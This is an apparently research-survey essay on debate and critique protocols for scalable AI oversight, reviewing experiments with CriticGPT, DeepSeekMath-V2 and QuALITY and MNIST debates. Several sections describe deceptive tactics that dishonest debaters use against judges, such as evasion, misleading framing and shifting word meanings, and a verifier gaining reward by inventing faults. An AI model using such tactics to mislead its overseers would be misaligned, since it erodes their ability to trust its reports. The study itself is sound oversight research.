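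Their other main result needs no critic when the argument as a whole is robust. The prover records every question to the black box with its answer, commits to the record with a hash, and gives a cryptographic proof that these answers lead to the conclusion. The checker then looks up random entries and asks the black box those questions again. Suppose the conclusion would survive errors in any 1% of the answers. If the conclusion is false, more than 1% of the entries must be wrong, so 299 random checks will find an error at least 95% of the time. Neither the number of checks nor the number of messages grows with the length of the record. A robust argument therefore doesn't need a deep debate if the prover can work through it in full. Recursion is for trees too big to work through in full, because Alice only has to produce the branches Bob picks.

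### Do sensitive arguments deserve suspicion?

According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, "one should be very suspicious" of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and fails if one of them changes. Chen and colleagues agree that a conclusion means little if a few human errors could overturn it. This is a good reason to distrust a chain of thirty shaky judgments, but the shakiness is as much of a problem as the chain. If people get each step right 99.99% of the time, a thirty-step argument is still 99.7% reliable. Random checks would probably miss a single bad step, but that doesn't make the argument weak.

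Many respectable arguments have this form. Someone who sues for breach of contract generally has to show that a contract existed, that the other side broke it and that this caused a loss, and the claim fails if any of these is missing. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* lists legal arguments among those with a small ρ. That seems right for a dozen witnesses to the same event, but not for the elements of a legal claim. With three elements, ρ is 3, which is lower than for the 66 papers, so a deeper debate is practical for a short conjunction but not for a long one. Chen and colleagues open with the example of an AI that drafts a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. With 400 passages, ρ is 400, so their example doesn't fit their assumption of robustness.

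One suggestion for making an argument more robust is to ask several people each question and take the majority answer. This protects against a careless answer, but it doesn't make a false step easier to find. If five people assess each of 30 steps and one step is false, a check of one random step still has a one in 30 chance of landing on it. Lowering ρ requires separate evidence for the conclusion. Engineers can sometimes design a system to provide this. An aircraft that can fly on either of two engines supports an OR argument about thrust, though it may still depend on a single fuel system.

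Brown-Cohen and Irving use a majority-vote method that goes back to von Neumann to show that a stable argument is possible when there is enough independent evidence. But the protocol doesn't check independence, and people may be unable to judge it themselves. For example, they may count five studies as separate evidence when all five reuse the same faulty dataset.

For mathematics, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that the debaters write proofs in Lean, where a computer can check every line, and keep debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. Sensitivity isn't a problem when a program checks the whole proof. This helps only with claims that someone can formalise, so it leaves out most legal elements and many engineering requirements.

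Nobody knows how many of the remaining questions have stable arguments. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, wrote that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples of obfuscation. The 2025 stability condition ruled out any proof that needs all its steps. The current one admits such proofs, but with ρ = q. But Barnes thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, proposed testing this with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. An honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in that case.

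Barnes also hopes for a protocol that can detect when the debaters would know which branch contains a flaw. Long conjunctions would then be practical, because Bob would no longer be guessing.

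## When does a critique itself need an answer?

In the lamp debate, a false objection does no harm, because if Bob names a line that is correct, the judge checks it and Alice wins without having to reply. Objections in ordinary language are often harder to check. A critic might claim that a program crashes on empty input, or that a study's sample is biased. A judge who can't test the objection may believe it even if it is false, and a single-critique protocol gives the proposer no chance to reply.

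### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, a proposer gives 100 answers, 70 of them right. The critic objects to all 100, so 30 objections are true and 70 are false. The judge rejects an answer whenever they uphold the objection to it.

| Judge | True objections upheld | False objections upheld | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
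| Easily misled, no rebuttal | 90% | 40% | 3 | 28 | 31 |
| Easily misled, after a rebuttal | 80% | 10% | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Discerning, no rebuttal | 90% | 5% | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Discerning, after a rebuttal | 80% | 3% | 6 | 2.1 | 8.1 |

In both cases, the rebuttal leads the judge to reject some true objections as well as some false ones. For the easily misled judge, it prevents far more errors than it causes. Without it, this judge would do slightly better to ignore the critic and accept everything, which would result in 30 errors. The discerning judge already rejects most false objections, so the rebuttal causes more errors than it prevents.

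Let w be the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a rebuttal lowers the share of true objections upheld by a, and the share of false objections upheld by b. It reduces the number of errors when

(1 − w) × b > w × a.

When w is 30% and a is ten percentage points, b must exceed 4.3 points for a rebuttal to help. A judge who already upholds fewer than 4.3% of false objections can't gain from such a rebuttal, however well the proposer argues.

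False objections matter more as the proposer improves, because there are more right answers to reject by mistake. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, an educational AI company that runs 21 automated evaluators on its product. Real failures there are so rare that, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, false alarms far outnumber them. If one answer in 1,000 is bad, for example, there are about ten false alarms for each real failure.

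### How often do critics invent faults?

In their 2022 experiments, Saunders and colleagues made their model write a critique even when a summary was perfect. One summary misspelled "principles" as "principals", and the model produced five objections to that word. A human rater accepted the three that gave the right spelling and rejected the two that recommended adding an "l" or an "a".

With the model's help, people found the flaws planted in misleading summaries 45% of the time, up from 27% without it. The writers of those summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help barely raised the share of invalid critiques. But people had already chosen which of the model's suggestions to use. The paper warns that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one.

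*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to find faults in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs, so each had at least one known fault, and then rated the critiques. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints.

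The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also one that didn't exist. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and giving each a bonus for every passage it flagged. They didn't know which balance would be best for training. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the ones they disagreed with, the resulting critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own.

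The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, new reviewers read its critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar extent. CriticGPT found problems that people had missed, but about three-quarters of its reports made no substantial difference to the rating. McAleese and colleagues concede that a single critique may be much weaker than a debate in which the models can explain problems to the user.

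Newer critics are more accurate, though their accuracy depends heavily on the subject. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems reviewed clean copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, and a panel decided which of their objections were clearly false. On the astrophysics papers, 8.7% of GPT-5.5's objections were false, compared with 1.0% of Claude's. With a more structured prompt, GPT-5.5's rate fell to 3.4% and Claude's rose to 5.2%.

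For the leading systems combined, only 3% of general objections were false, compared with 30% of objections to the mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A judge who can't follow the mathematics could be badly misled by a single critique of it, and a proposer who can point to the critic's mistake would have a good case for a rebuttal.

These rates depend on what researchers count as false. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examines 100 objections from an AI critic that matched nothing on a reference list of the limitations of the papers it reviewed. It classifies 67 as not strictly errors, because they were more specific than the list or raised plausible points that the list left out, and only 13 as plainly incorrect. The paper was assessing its own system's output, so this classification may be generous, but a test that counts every unlisted objection as false will exaggerate the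 problem.

An objection can also be true and still mislead the judge. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) describes a critic that rejected 181 of 195 solutions whose final answers were right. Human reviewers checked eight of the rejections and agreed with all eight. The solutions often relied on invented relations, or on theorems whose conditions they didn't meet. About 12% of the rejections concerned facts about the figure that the text didn't settle, so some may have been too harsh. Critiques like these may be enough for a judge who has to decide whether the proof is valid, but if the judge has to decide whether the answer is right, the proposer needs another message to show that it is right despite the objection.

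### Can someone else check the critique?

Someone other than the proposer can reply to a critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original work, because the critique has already picked out the important steps. They tested this with 32 graduates and 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five kinds of exam.

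Some participants answered the questions. Others read two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants also read two critiques before answering. Accuracy in mathematics was 66% at the first level, 83% at the second, 91% at the third and 94% at the fourth.

Much of this improvement could come from the extra work, since a critique of critiques builds on four earlier contributions. The researchers therefore compared critiques of critiques with majority votes that took about the same total effort.

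| Exam | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure reasoning | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

The critique of critiques was never worse than a vote among critiques, and at most four points better. With 64 questions, four points is only two or three answers.

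The same participants also judged AI work on harder exams. The next table shows their accuracy as they saw more of the Qwen2.5 models' output.

| Exam and model size | No AI help | Two AI answers | With AI critiques | With critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
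| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Most of the gain came from reading the answers. Critiques helped in three of the four cases, while critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in three. This is weak evidence about rebuttals in a debate, because the differences are small and the critics were giving their own view of the question instead of trying to defeat an opponent. Still, it suggests that adding another layer of AI comment doesn't necessarily help a judge.

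The models did poorly when they critiqued their own work. Wen and colleagues gave each model hard questions it had already answered twice, once correctly and once incorrectly. At the critique level, Gemma 2 9B got 42% of these right and Qwen2.5 14B got 56%. Adding another level of critique raised Gemma to 47% and left Qwen at 56%. When both earlier answers were wrong, Qwen's critiques reached the right answer only 1% of the time. These are small models from 2024, and nobody had trained them for the task.

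Training can improve critiques, but the reward has to cover the right thing. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the faults in a mathematical proof and gives it a score of 0, ½ or 1. Experts had scored the same proofs, and the verifier's reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

The verifier could still earn the full reward for a proof that deserved 0 by scoring it 0 and inventing the faults. So experts also graded the verifier's critiques, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those grades. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. An invented fault could now reduce the reward to zero even when the score was right.

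The average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier assigned these grades, so part of the rise may have come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier grades highly rather than from better critiques.

Shao and colleagues then used the two models to label new proofs. The verifier wrote several critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier checked each critique several times if it reported a fault. Such a critique counted only if most of the checks confirmed it. If each check were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right 94% of the time, but checks by one model are probably less independent. In the last two rounds of training, the models' labels replaced human labels entirely.

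The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These scores don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes the training as debate-like, but the model that wrote the proof never responded to the critiques. Instead, the meta-verifier assessed each critique, and it had no stake in whether the proof passed. It could catch invented faults but not missed ones, because it only checked the faults listed in the critique.

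### How a rebuttal can help the liar

The calculation assumed that a rebuttal defeats more false objections than true ones, which isn't always so in debates between people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that their team at OpenAI ran in late 2019, using puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. In the early versions, the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters. The results were unreliable even when very smart judges spent about an hour on a debate.

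Dishonest debaters often avoided questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. When a transcript contained several such exchanges, judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

Some dishonest debaters also won by setting a misleading framework. They split the problem up in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they only attacked that framework than when they presented their own case. Any protocol that only lets the critic attack has this weakness, because the judge may never hear the right way to approach the problem.

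The hardest tactic to stop was changing the meaning of a word. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". No single meaning of "its displacement" makes both steps true. If the critic asks whether the displacement increases, the debater means the ice alone, which sinks and displaces more water. If the critic asks why the water would spill, the debater means the ice and the air together, because a rise in their total displacement would make the water spill.

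A rebuttal makes this tactic possible because the debater can choose a meaning after seeing which step the critic attacks. The critic then needs a fourth message to explain that the earlier step required the other meaning. The team found this explanation hard to fit into the available space and hard for judges to follow.

### Cross-examination

The team addressed this by letting a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent. The copy has seen the debate only up to the point where the opponent made the disputed statement, so it doesn't know which step the critic will attack. The questioning happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes.

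Barnes and colleagues give an example with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater could say that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the second range includes 5, both counts are right, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it doesn't, the second count is wrong, because 7 is the only prime in the range.

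Without cross-examination, the opponent can say that "between 5 and 10" includes 5 when the honest debater attacks the second count, and that it excludes 5 when the honest debater objects to double counting. So before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent what the phrase means. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater can now attack the second count and quote this reply if the opponent changes the definition. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead.

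In theory, the same device lets debate settle more questions. In the halving debate about a computer, Alice has to state the memory's contents at each midpoint. If the memory is too large for the judge to read, she can give only a short description that fits a vast number of possible contents. She can then defend the first half of the computation under one interpretation and the second half under another, so Bob can't show that either half is wrong.

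With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate for any one bit of the memory at any step. The theory assumes he can predict the copies' answers, so he can act as if Alice had written out the entire record, find a wrong step in it, and steer the debate there. Alice then has to state the few bits involved in that step. If they match the copies' answers, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If they don't, Bob quotes the copies to show that she has changed her account.

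This is how cross-examination extends the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP when the debaters have unlimited computing power. Complexity theorists expect NEXP to be the larger class but haven't proved it.

Copies may not answer consistently, so a debater can ask the same question about ten times and choose which reply to show. If 60% of copies would give the answer Bob needs, the chance of getting it at least once in ten attempts is over 99.9%. Inconsistency could also hurt an honest debater, since, as a reader of the writeup pointed out, two honest players might answer a sufficiently obscure question differently.

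Training may also be unstable. A dishonest debater wants to give answers that its opponent can't predict but that all of its own copies will agree on. The authors compare this to team rock-paper-scissors in which all players are copies of one another and teammates lose unless they make the same move. They think cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning that for any pair of strategies, at least one side would want to switch.

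### Who should speak last?

In a single-critique protocol the critic speaks last, so the judge is more likely to reject right answers. If the proposer replies, the judge is more likely to accept wrong ones. Which protocol is better depends on which mistake is worse. With the rebuttal, the easily misled judge in the calculation accepts 21 more right answers but also three more wrong ones. If accepting a wrong answer is more than seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one, even this judge does better without the rebuttal.

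Barnes and colleagues tried to remove the advantage of speaking first or last. Under their rules, both debaters simultaneously present their arguments, then simultaneously object to each other's. Each debater can concede an objection or challenge it. If a debater challenges one, the next round is about that objection alone, so the judge never has to weigh an unanswered objection against a long defence.

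The judge still has to interpret concessions. The rules told judges to assume that a conceded objection was probably valid, but the authors were fairly sure that this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that, even a poor one. The honest debater may then concede the objection because it doesn't threaten the rest of the argument, and challenging it would make the whole debate depend on a side issue.

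### Must the critic object?

The critic in the calculation makes false objections only because it has to object to every answer. Suppose instead that the critic may agree, and objects to 27 of the 30 wrong answers and seven of the 70 right ones. The easily misled judge accepts an answer whenever the critic does, and otherwise upholds 90% of true objections and 40% of false ones, as before. The judge then makes 8.5 errors without a rebuttal, fewer than the 13 that remained after the rebuttal in the original example.

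Many designs nevertheless push the critic to disagree. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), one AI agent gives a verdict and the prompt encourages a second agent to reach a different one. Standard debate assigns the two sides opposing answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead proposes a process modelled on mediation. It concedes that a fundamentally dishonest model could exploit either method.

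A critic that is free to agree may agree too often. Elasky and colleagues used such a critic, and for every pair of models it endorsed wrong answers more often than it invented objections to right ones. In 85–100% of the mistaken endorsements, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing instead of checking it. Weak judges have a similar bias. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 60–65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges in *SLMJury* (2026).

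When the critic endorses a wrong answer, a rebuttal can't correct the mistake, because both debaters are telling the judge the same thing. If the critic in the calculation objected to only 15 of the 30 wrong answers, the total would rise to 19.3 errors. A perfect rebuttal from the proposer could remove only the 2.8 errors caused by false objections. This may be one reason removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.

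The best incentive would reward the critic for being right, whether it objects or agrees. The DeepSeek verifier comes close, because it earns the full reward for giving a sound proof a score of 1 and so doesn't need to find an objection. But this reward requires a trusted score for each proof, and the judge has no such score for the questions that debate is meant to settle.

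## Do more rounds help a judge who cannot see the evidence?

In many debate experiments, the debaters read a long text or see a whole image, and the judge sees only the parts they reveal. This gap in knowledge stands in for a gap in ability, which Irving and colleagues describe as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The debaters can make any claim about the evidence, but they can't fake it, because they may reveal only real pixels or quotations that software has checked.

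When the judge cannot see the evidence, each round can bring in new facts, so extra rounds can help, and enough of them are bound to. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the two debaters could together quote about 1.8% of a story per round, so after about 55 rounds the judge could have read the whole story and would no longer need anyone's arguments. Whether debate collapses into a single critique depends on whether a few rounds help the judge more than the same facts delivered all at once.

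### Four pixels or six

The earliest test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It was right 48.2% of the time with four pixels and 59.4% with six. This network then judged debates between two players who could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. Accuracy rose to 85.2% with four pixels and 88.9% with six.

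The judge sees the same number of pixels with or without a debate, so the gain can't come from extra evidence. Much of it comes from requiring the liar to name a wrong digit before play starts. The liar gets nine tries at each image, one for each wrong digit, and a single success counts as a win. Irving and colleagues also tried a version in which the liar could steer the judge towards any wrong digit as the game went on.

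| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to adapt | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, letting two opponents pick them adds 11.5 points, and tying the liar to one digit adds another 25.5.

The same rule affects how much it helps to reply. When the liar can adapt, the honest player wins 51.0% of four-pixel games by moving first and 68.4% by moving second, which also gives the honest player the last word. When the liar has named a digit, moving second raises the win rate only from 83.8% to 86.7%, because a liar who can't change the story leaves much less to respond to.

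Going from four pixels to six adds two messages. The gain is 14.7 points against a liar who can adapt, but only 3.7 against one who can't. The comparison is imperfect because the six-pixel and four-pixel judges were trained differently. But the players simulated 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge, so they probably came closer to best play than any debater who uses words.

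More rounds could not have fixed some of the remaining errors. Players could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest player could not show the dark gap that rules out an 8, and the judge often accepted that a 5 was an 8.

The same paper describes a game for people in which the rounds carry almost no evidence. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel in the entire debate. Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who must argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They go on until they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. The judge needs the earlier messages because they determine which pixel will settle the question. If Bob could disprove one of Alice's claims about a pixel by revealing it but doesn't, he in effect admits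 that the claim is true. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie when they played informally, but left proper experiments for later.

### Two null results

Most hidden-evidence debates in ordinary language use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mainly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three snippets from the story. The writers did not respond to each other's arguments. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any arguments or snippets that came with it.

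Showing workers the snippets improved their accuracy, but adding the arguments didn't improve it further. In the largest group of questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets added, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. Nearly a quarter of those who answered a later survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested the researchers' suspicion that debate needs replies. New writers attacked the existing arguments and could add snippets. The original arguments had not responded to each other, so these attacks were the first direct replies, and the experiment tested the value of a critique rather than a rebuttal. Sixteen judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, gave one verdict after reading the arguments and another after reading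 the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes for each verdict and could look at the story.

| What judges saw besides the story | Pay rule | Correct before counter-material | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets and arguments | Abstain if under 60% sure | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Snippets only | Abstain if under 60% sure | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Snippets and arguments | Abstain if under 75% sure | 60.6% | 64.7% |
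| Snippets only | Abstain if under 75% sure | 63.3% | 66.7% |

Under the stricter pay rule, the judges became more willing to answer and got more questions right the second time. But this happened almost as much when they saw no arguments, so new snippets or extra time could explain it. None of the differences in accuracy was significant once the researchers excluded abstentions. Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they attacked.

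One of their examples suggests why a reply might have added little. The question is about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters. The writer defending the right answer had already pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The counter-argument repeated this and added a quotation in which the ship says that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". The quotation is useful evidence, but the writer knew the wrong answer from the start and could have included it in the opening argument. In this respect, QuALITY debates are like the MNIST games in which the liar has to name a digit first.

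### Hiding the story completely

In Parrish and colleagues' study, judges could search the story themselves. In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only the debaters' arguments and verified quotes from the story. The judges could also ask questions between rounds and continue for as long as they liked. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

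This improvement on 2022 may not be due to the longer debates, because several other things had also changed, including the comparison. Parrish and colleagues had tested whether arguments added anything to a good set of snippets. Michael and colleagues tested whether two debaters were better than one consultant, and had no condition in which judges read the quotes without the arguments.

Judges chose when to end each debate, and each extra round lowered their score slightly. A judge who was 90% sure needed to gain only about two percentage points of confidence for another round to be worthwhile. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. A quarter of the debates that were judged wrongly, about six, ended after one round. This is weak evidence for continuing, because the number is small and judges tend to stop early when the case looks clear, so many of their correct verdicts may also have come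 after one round.

Michael and colleagues make a different argument for open-ended debates. If the judge can always ask for another round, a debater has to write every message knowing that the opponent might answer it. The threat of a rebuttal may therefore discourage lies even when nobody makes one. Testing this would require debates that all end after the same number of rounds, with only some debaters knowing that number in advance.

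Extra rounds are less useful if the debaters have nothing new to add. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debates ran longer, at 3.8 rounds on average, and judges were right 78% of the time, which was not significantly different from their accuracy in human debates. The two sides could quote 500 characters per round, of which human debaters used 362 on new material and GPT-4 used 127. About 35% of what GPT-4 quoted had already appeared in the debate, compared with 3% for human debaters.

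### Experiments that changed the number of rounds

Earlier attempts at Anthropic to get models to debate over several rounds had failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes removing the exchange. Two copies of a Claude 2 model each wrote one argument with quotes, without seeing the other's. After training, an AI judge who read both arguments answered 77.7% of new questions correctly, compared with about 67% for a judge who saw only the questions and possible answers. Two arguments can therefore improve a judge's accuracy by around ten points even when neither responds to the other.

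Khan and colleagues compared debates of one to six rounds. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated each of 400 questions, using the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each message, and AI judges read the debates. The judges did best after one or two rounds. With more rounds, the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo judge got significantly worse, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about level. In consultancy, judges did better with more rounds, possibly because they kept asking questions and became less inclined to go along with the consultant.

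A one-round debate of this kind contains no replies, so the result goes further than a collapse into a single critique. Even the critique of the opponent's argument made no measurable difference for these judges. But with 400 questions, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small gain.

In Khan and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo was right 76% of the time after a three-round debate and 92.5% of the time when it could read the story, so the judge still had more to learn after the debate. The debaters seem to have wasted the later rounds. The researchers read every debate that a human judge got wrong and found that the honest debater had chosen poor quotes in 67% of them, often repeating old ones, and had not properly answered the opponent in 26%.

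Khan and colleagues suggest that dishonest debaters become more persuasive as a debate goes on. But when they had GPT-4-Turbo rate the drafts for each message, it rated the dishonest ones as less convincing in later rounds. Perhaps long debates mainly mislead weaker judges, which would fit the drop in GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a separate model for one-turn debates so that debaters could adapt to the shorter format. Judges were as accurate with one turn as with two, although they saw less of the story with one.

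Kenton and colleagues had also found no significant change when they cut debates from three turns to one. Their study covered a wider range of tasks than QuALITY alone, including mathematics, coding, logic and image questions as well as questions about hidden texts. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend a randomly assigned answer. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did little better than letting the judge answer directly.

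All the direct tests with a fully hidden story used AI judges, and people might use the extra rounds better. In Khan and colleagues' survey, none of the 16 human judges who replied said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful, though people can be wrong about what helps them. Human judges were just as accurate when they couldn't question the debaters between rounds, so the judge's questions are unlikely to explain why debate began to work in 2023.

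### Are the debaters just finding quotes?

All these gains might instead come from retrieval. The debaters search the story for useful passages, and the judge decides based on what they find. If so, one long message from each side with all the relevant quotes might work as well as a debate.

Both of the 2022 experiments fit this explanation, since arguments never improved on snippets alone. Khan and colleagues found a larger effect with an AI judge. The judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, much less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Without quotes, a debater can invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. When Khan and colleagues surveyed human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

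Arnesen and colleagues make a more direct comparison. In double consultancy, the judge reads a case for each answer, but the two consultants don't see each other's work.

| Questions | One consultant | Two consultants, no exchange | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant comes from the judge hearing both sides. On hard questions, 3.7 points of its 9-point advantage depend on the debaters being able to read each other. This is probably the best evidence in the QuALITY experiments that replies help, but the difference is small and doesn't separate the effect of a critique from that of a rebuttal.

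Retrieval must involve more than showing the judge more text. Michael and colleagues' consultants revealed an average of 5.8% of the story over four rounds, while their debaters revealed 3.5%, yet judges did worse with consultants. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, a dishonest consultant had withheld key evidence. This is a strong argument for having two people with opposite aims choose the quotes, but one long message from each would also work.

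A better argument for letting debaters reply to each other is that they managed with so little evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent could have refuted it and didn't. Bob's choice not to use a pixel works the same way. Simultaneous messages can't have this effect because neither debater has had a chance to object to the other's claims. So a round of replies might reduce how much evidence a judge needs, even if it doesn't change the final accuracy.

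### Changing a judge's mind without quotes

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text or verified quotes. In October 2026, they reported five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with AI judges. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Similar numbers of judges began with true and false general beliefs about the topic. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also wrongly answer a question about American policy towards them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each defended a statement, one true and one false.

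Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The judges who read debates started below chance, so they had more room to improve, but their gain was statistically significant.

AI judges had mixed results. When the researchers gave them no starting beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite statistically significant. When the researchers told models to hold particular beliefs, some improved, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is therefore a little too sweeping.

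Carro and colleagues did not vary the number of rounds. Every debate had three messages of up to 100 words from each side, and the judges gave their opinions only before and after the debate, so we can't tell from the results which message changed their minds. Discussion among the judges afterwards didn't help. Groups of people who had reached 63.0% after reading a debate were at 62.2% after discussing it.

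The authors think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The relevant facts were probably in the AI judges' training data but new to most people. This is the same as the retrieval explanation, except that the debaters draw on what they know instead of on a text. A person who has never heard of supersonic airliners may need to hear about them only once. But without checked quotes, the judge must also work out which debater's facts to believe, and an opponent's reply could help.

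### An experiment that would separate the two

To tell retrieval from exchange, an experimenter would have to keep the amount of evidence the same while changing the chance to reply. Suppose each debater may write 450 words in total and quote 750 characters of a hidden story. Each question would go through four versions, with different judges:

- **One message:** each debater writes everything at once, without seeing the other side.
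- **Blind instalments:** each debater writes three shorter messages, still without seeing the other side.
- **Exchange:** each debater writes three shorter messages and reads the opponent's earlier ones before each new one.
- **Bare quotes:** the judge sees only the quotes from the exchange, in the order in which they appear in the story.

The debaters would have to know which version they were in. If one message works as well as the exchange, retrieval is enough and the rounds are unnecessary. The blind instalments test whether judges just read short messages more carefully than long ones. If the bare quotes work as well as the exchange and both work better than one message, replies help by leading the debaters to better evidence. If the exchange works better than the bare quotes, the arguments account for part of the benefit. Stopping some exchanges after one reply from each side would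 then show whether later messages matter.

Long arguments don't necessarily cause problems for human judges. Khan and colleagues compared arguments of about 100 words with arguments of more than 300, and accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% across all their experiments with GPT-4 debaters. More than half of the judges they surveyed found the longer arguments easier to judge.

The choice of questions could determine the result. QuALITY's fixed answers make it easy to prepare for the opponent's case, which favours one long message. The MNIST results suggest that replies would help more if the dishonest debater could write a wrong answer and refine it during the debate, so the experiment should include both fixed-answer questions and questions that allow this.

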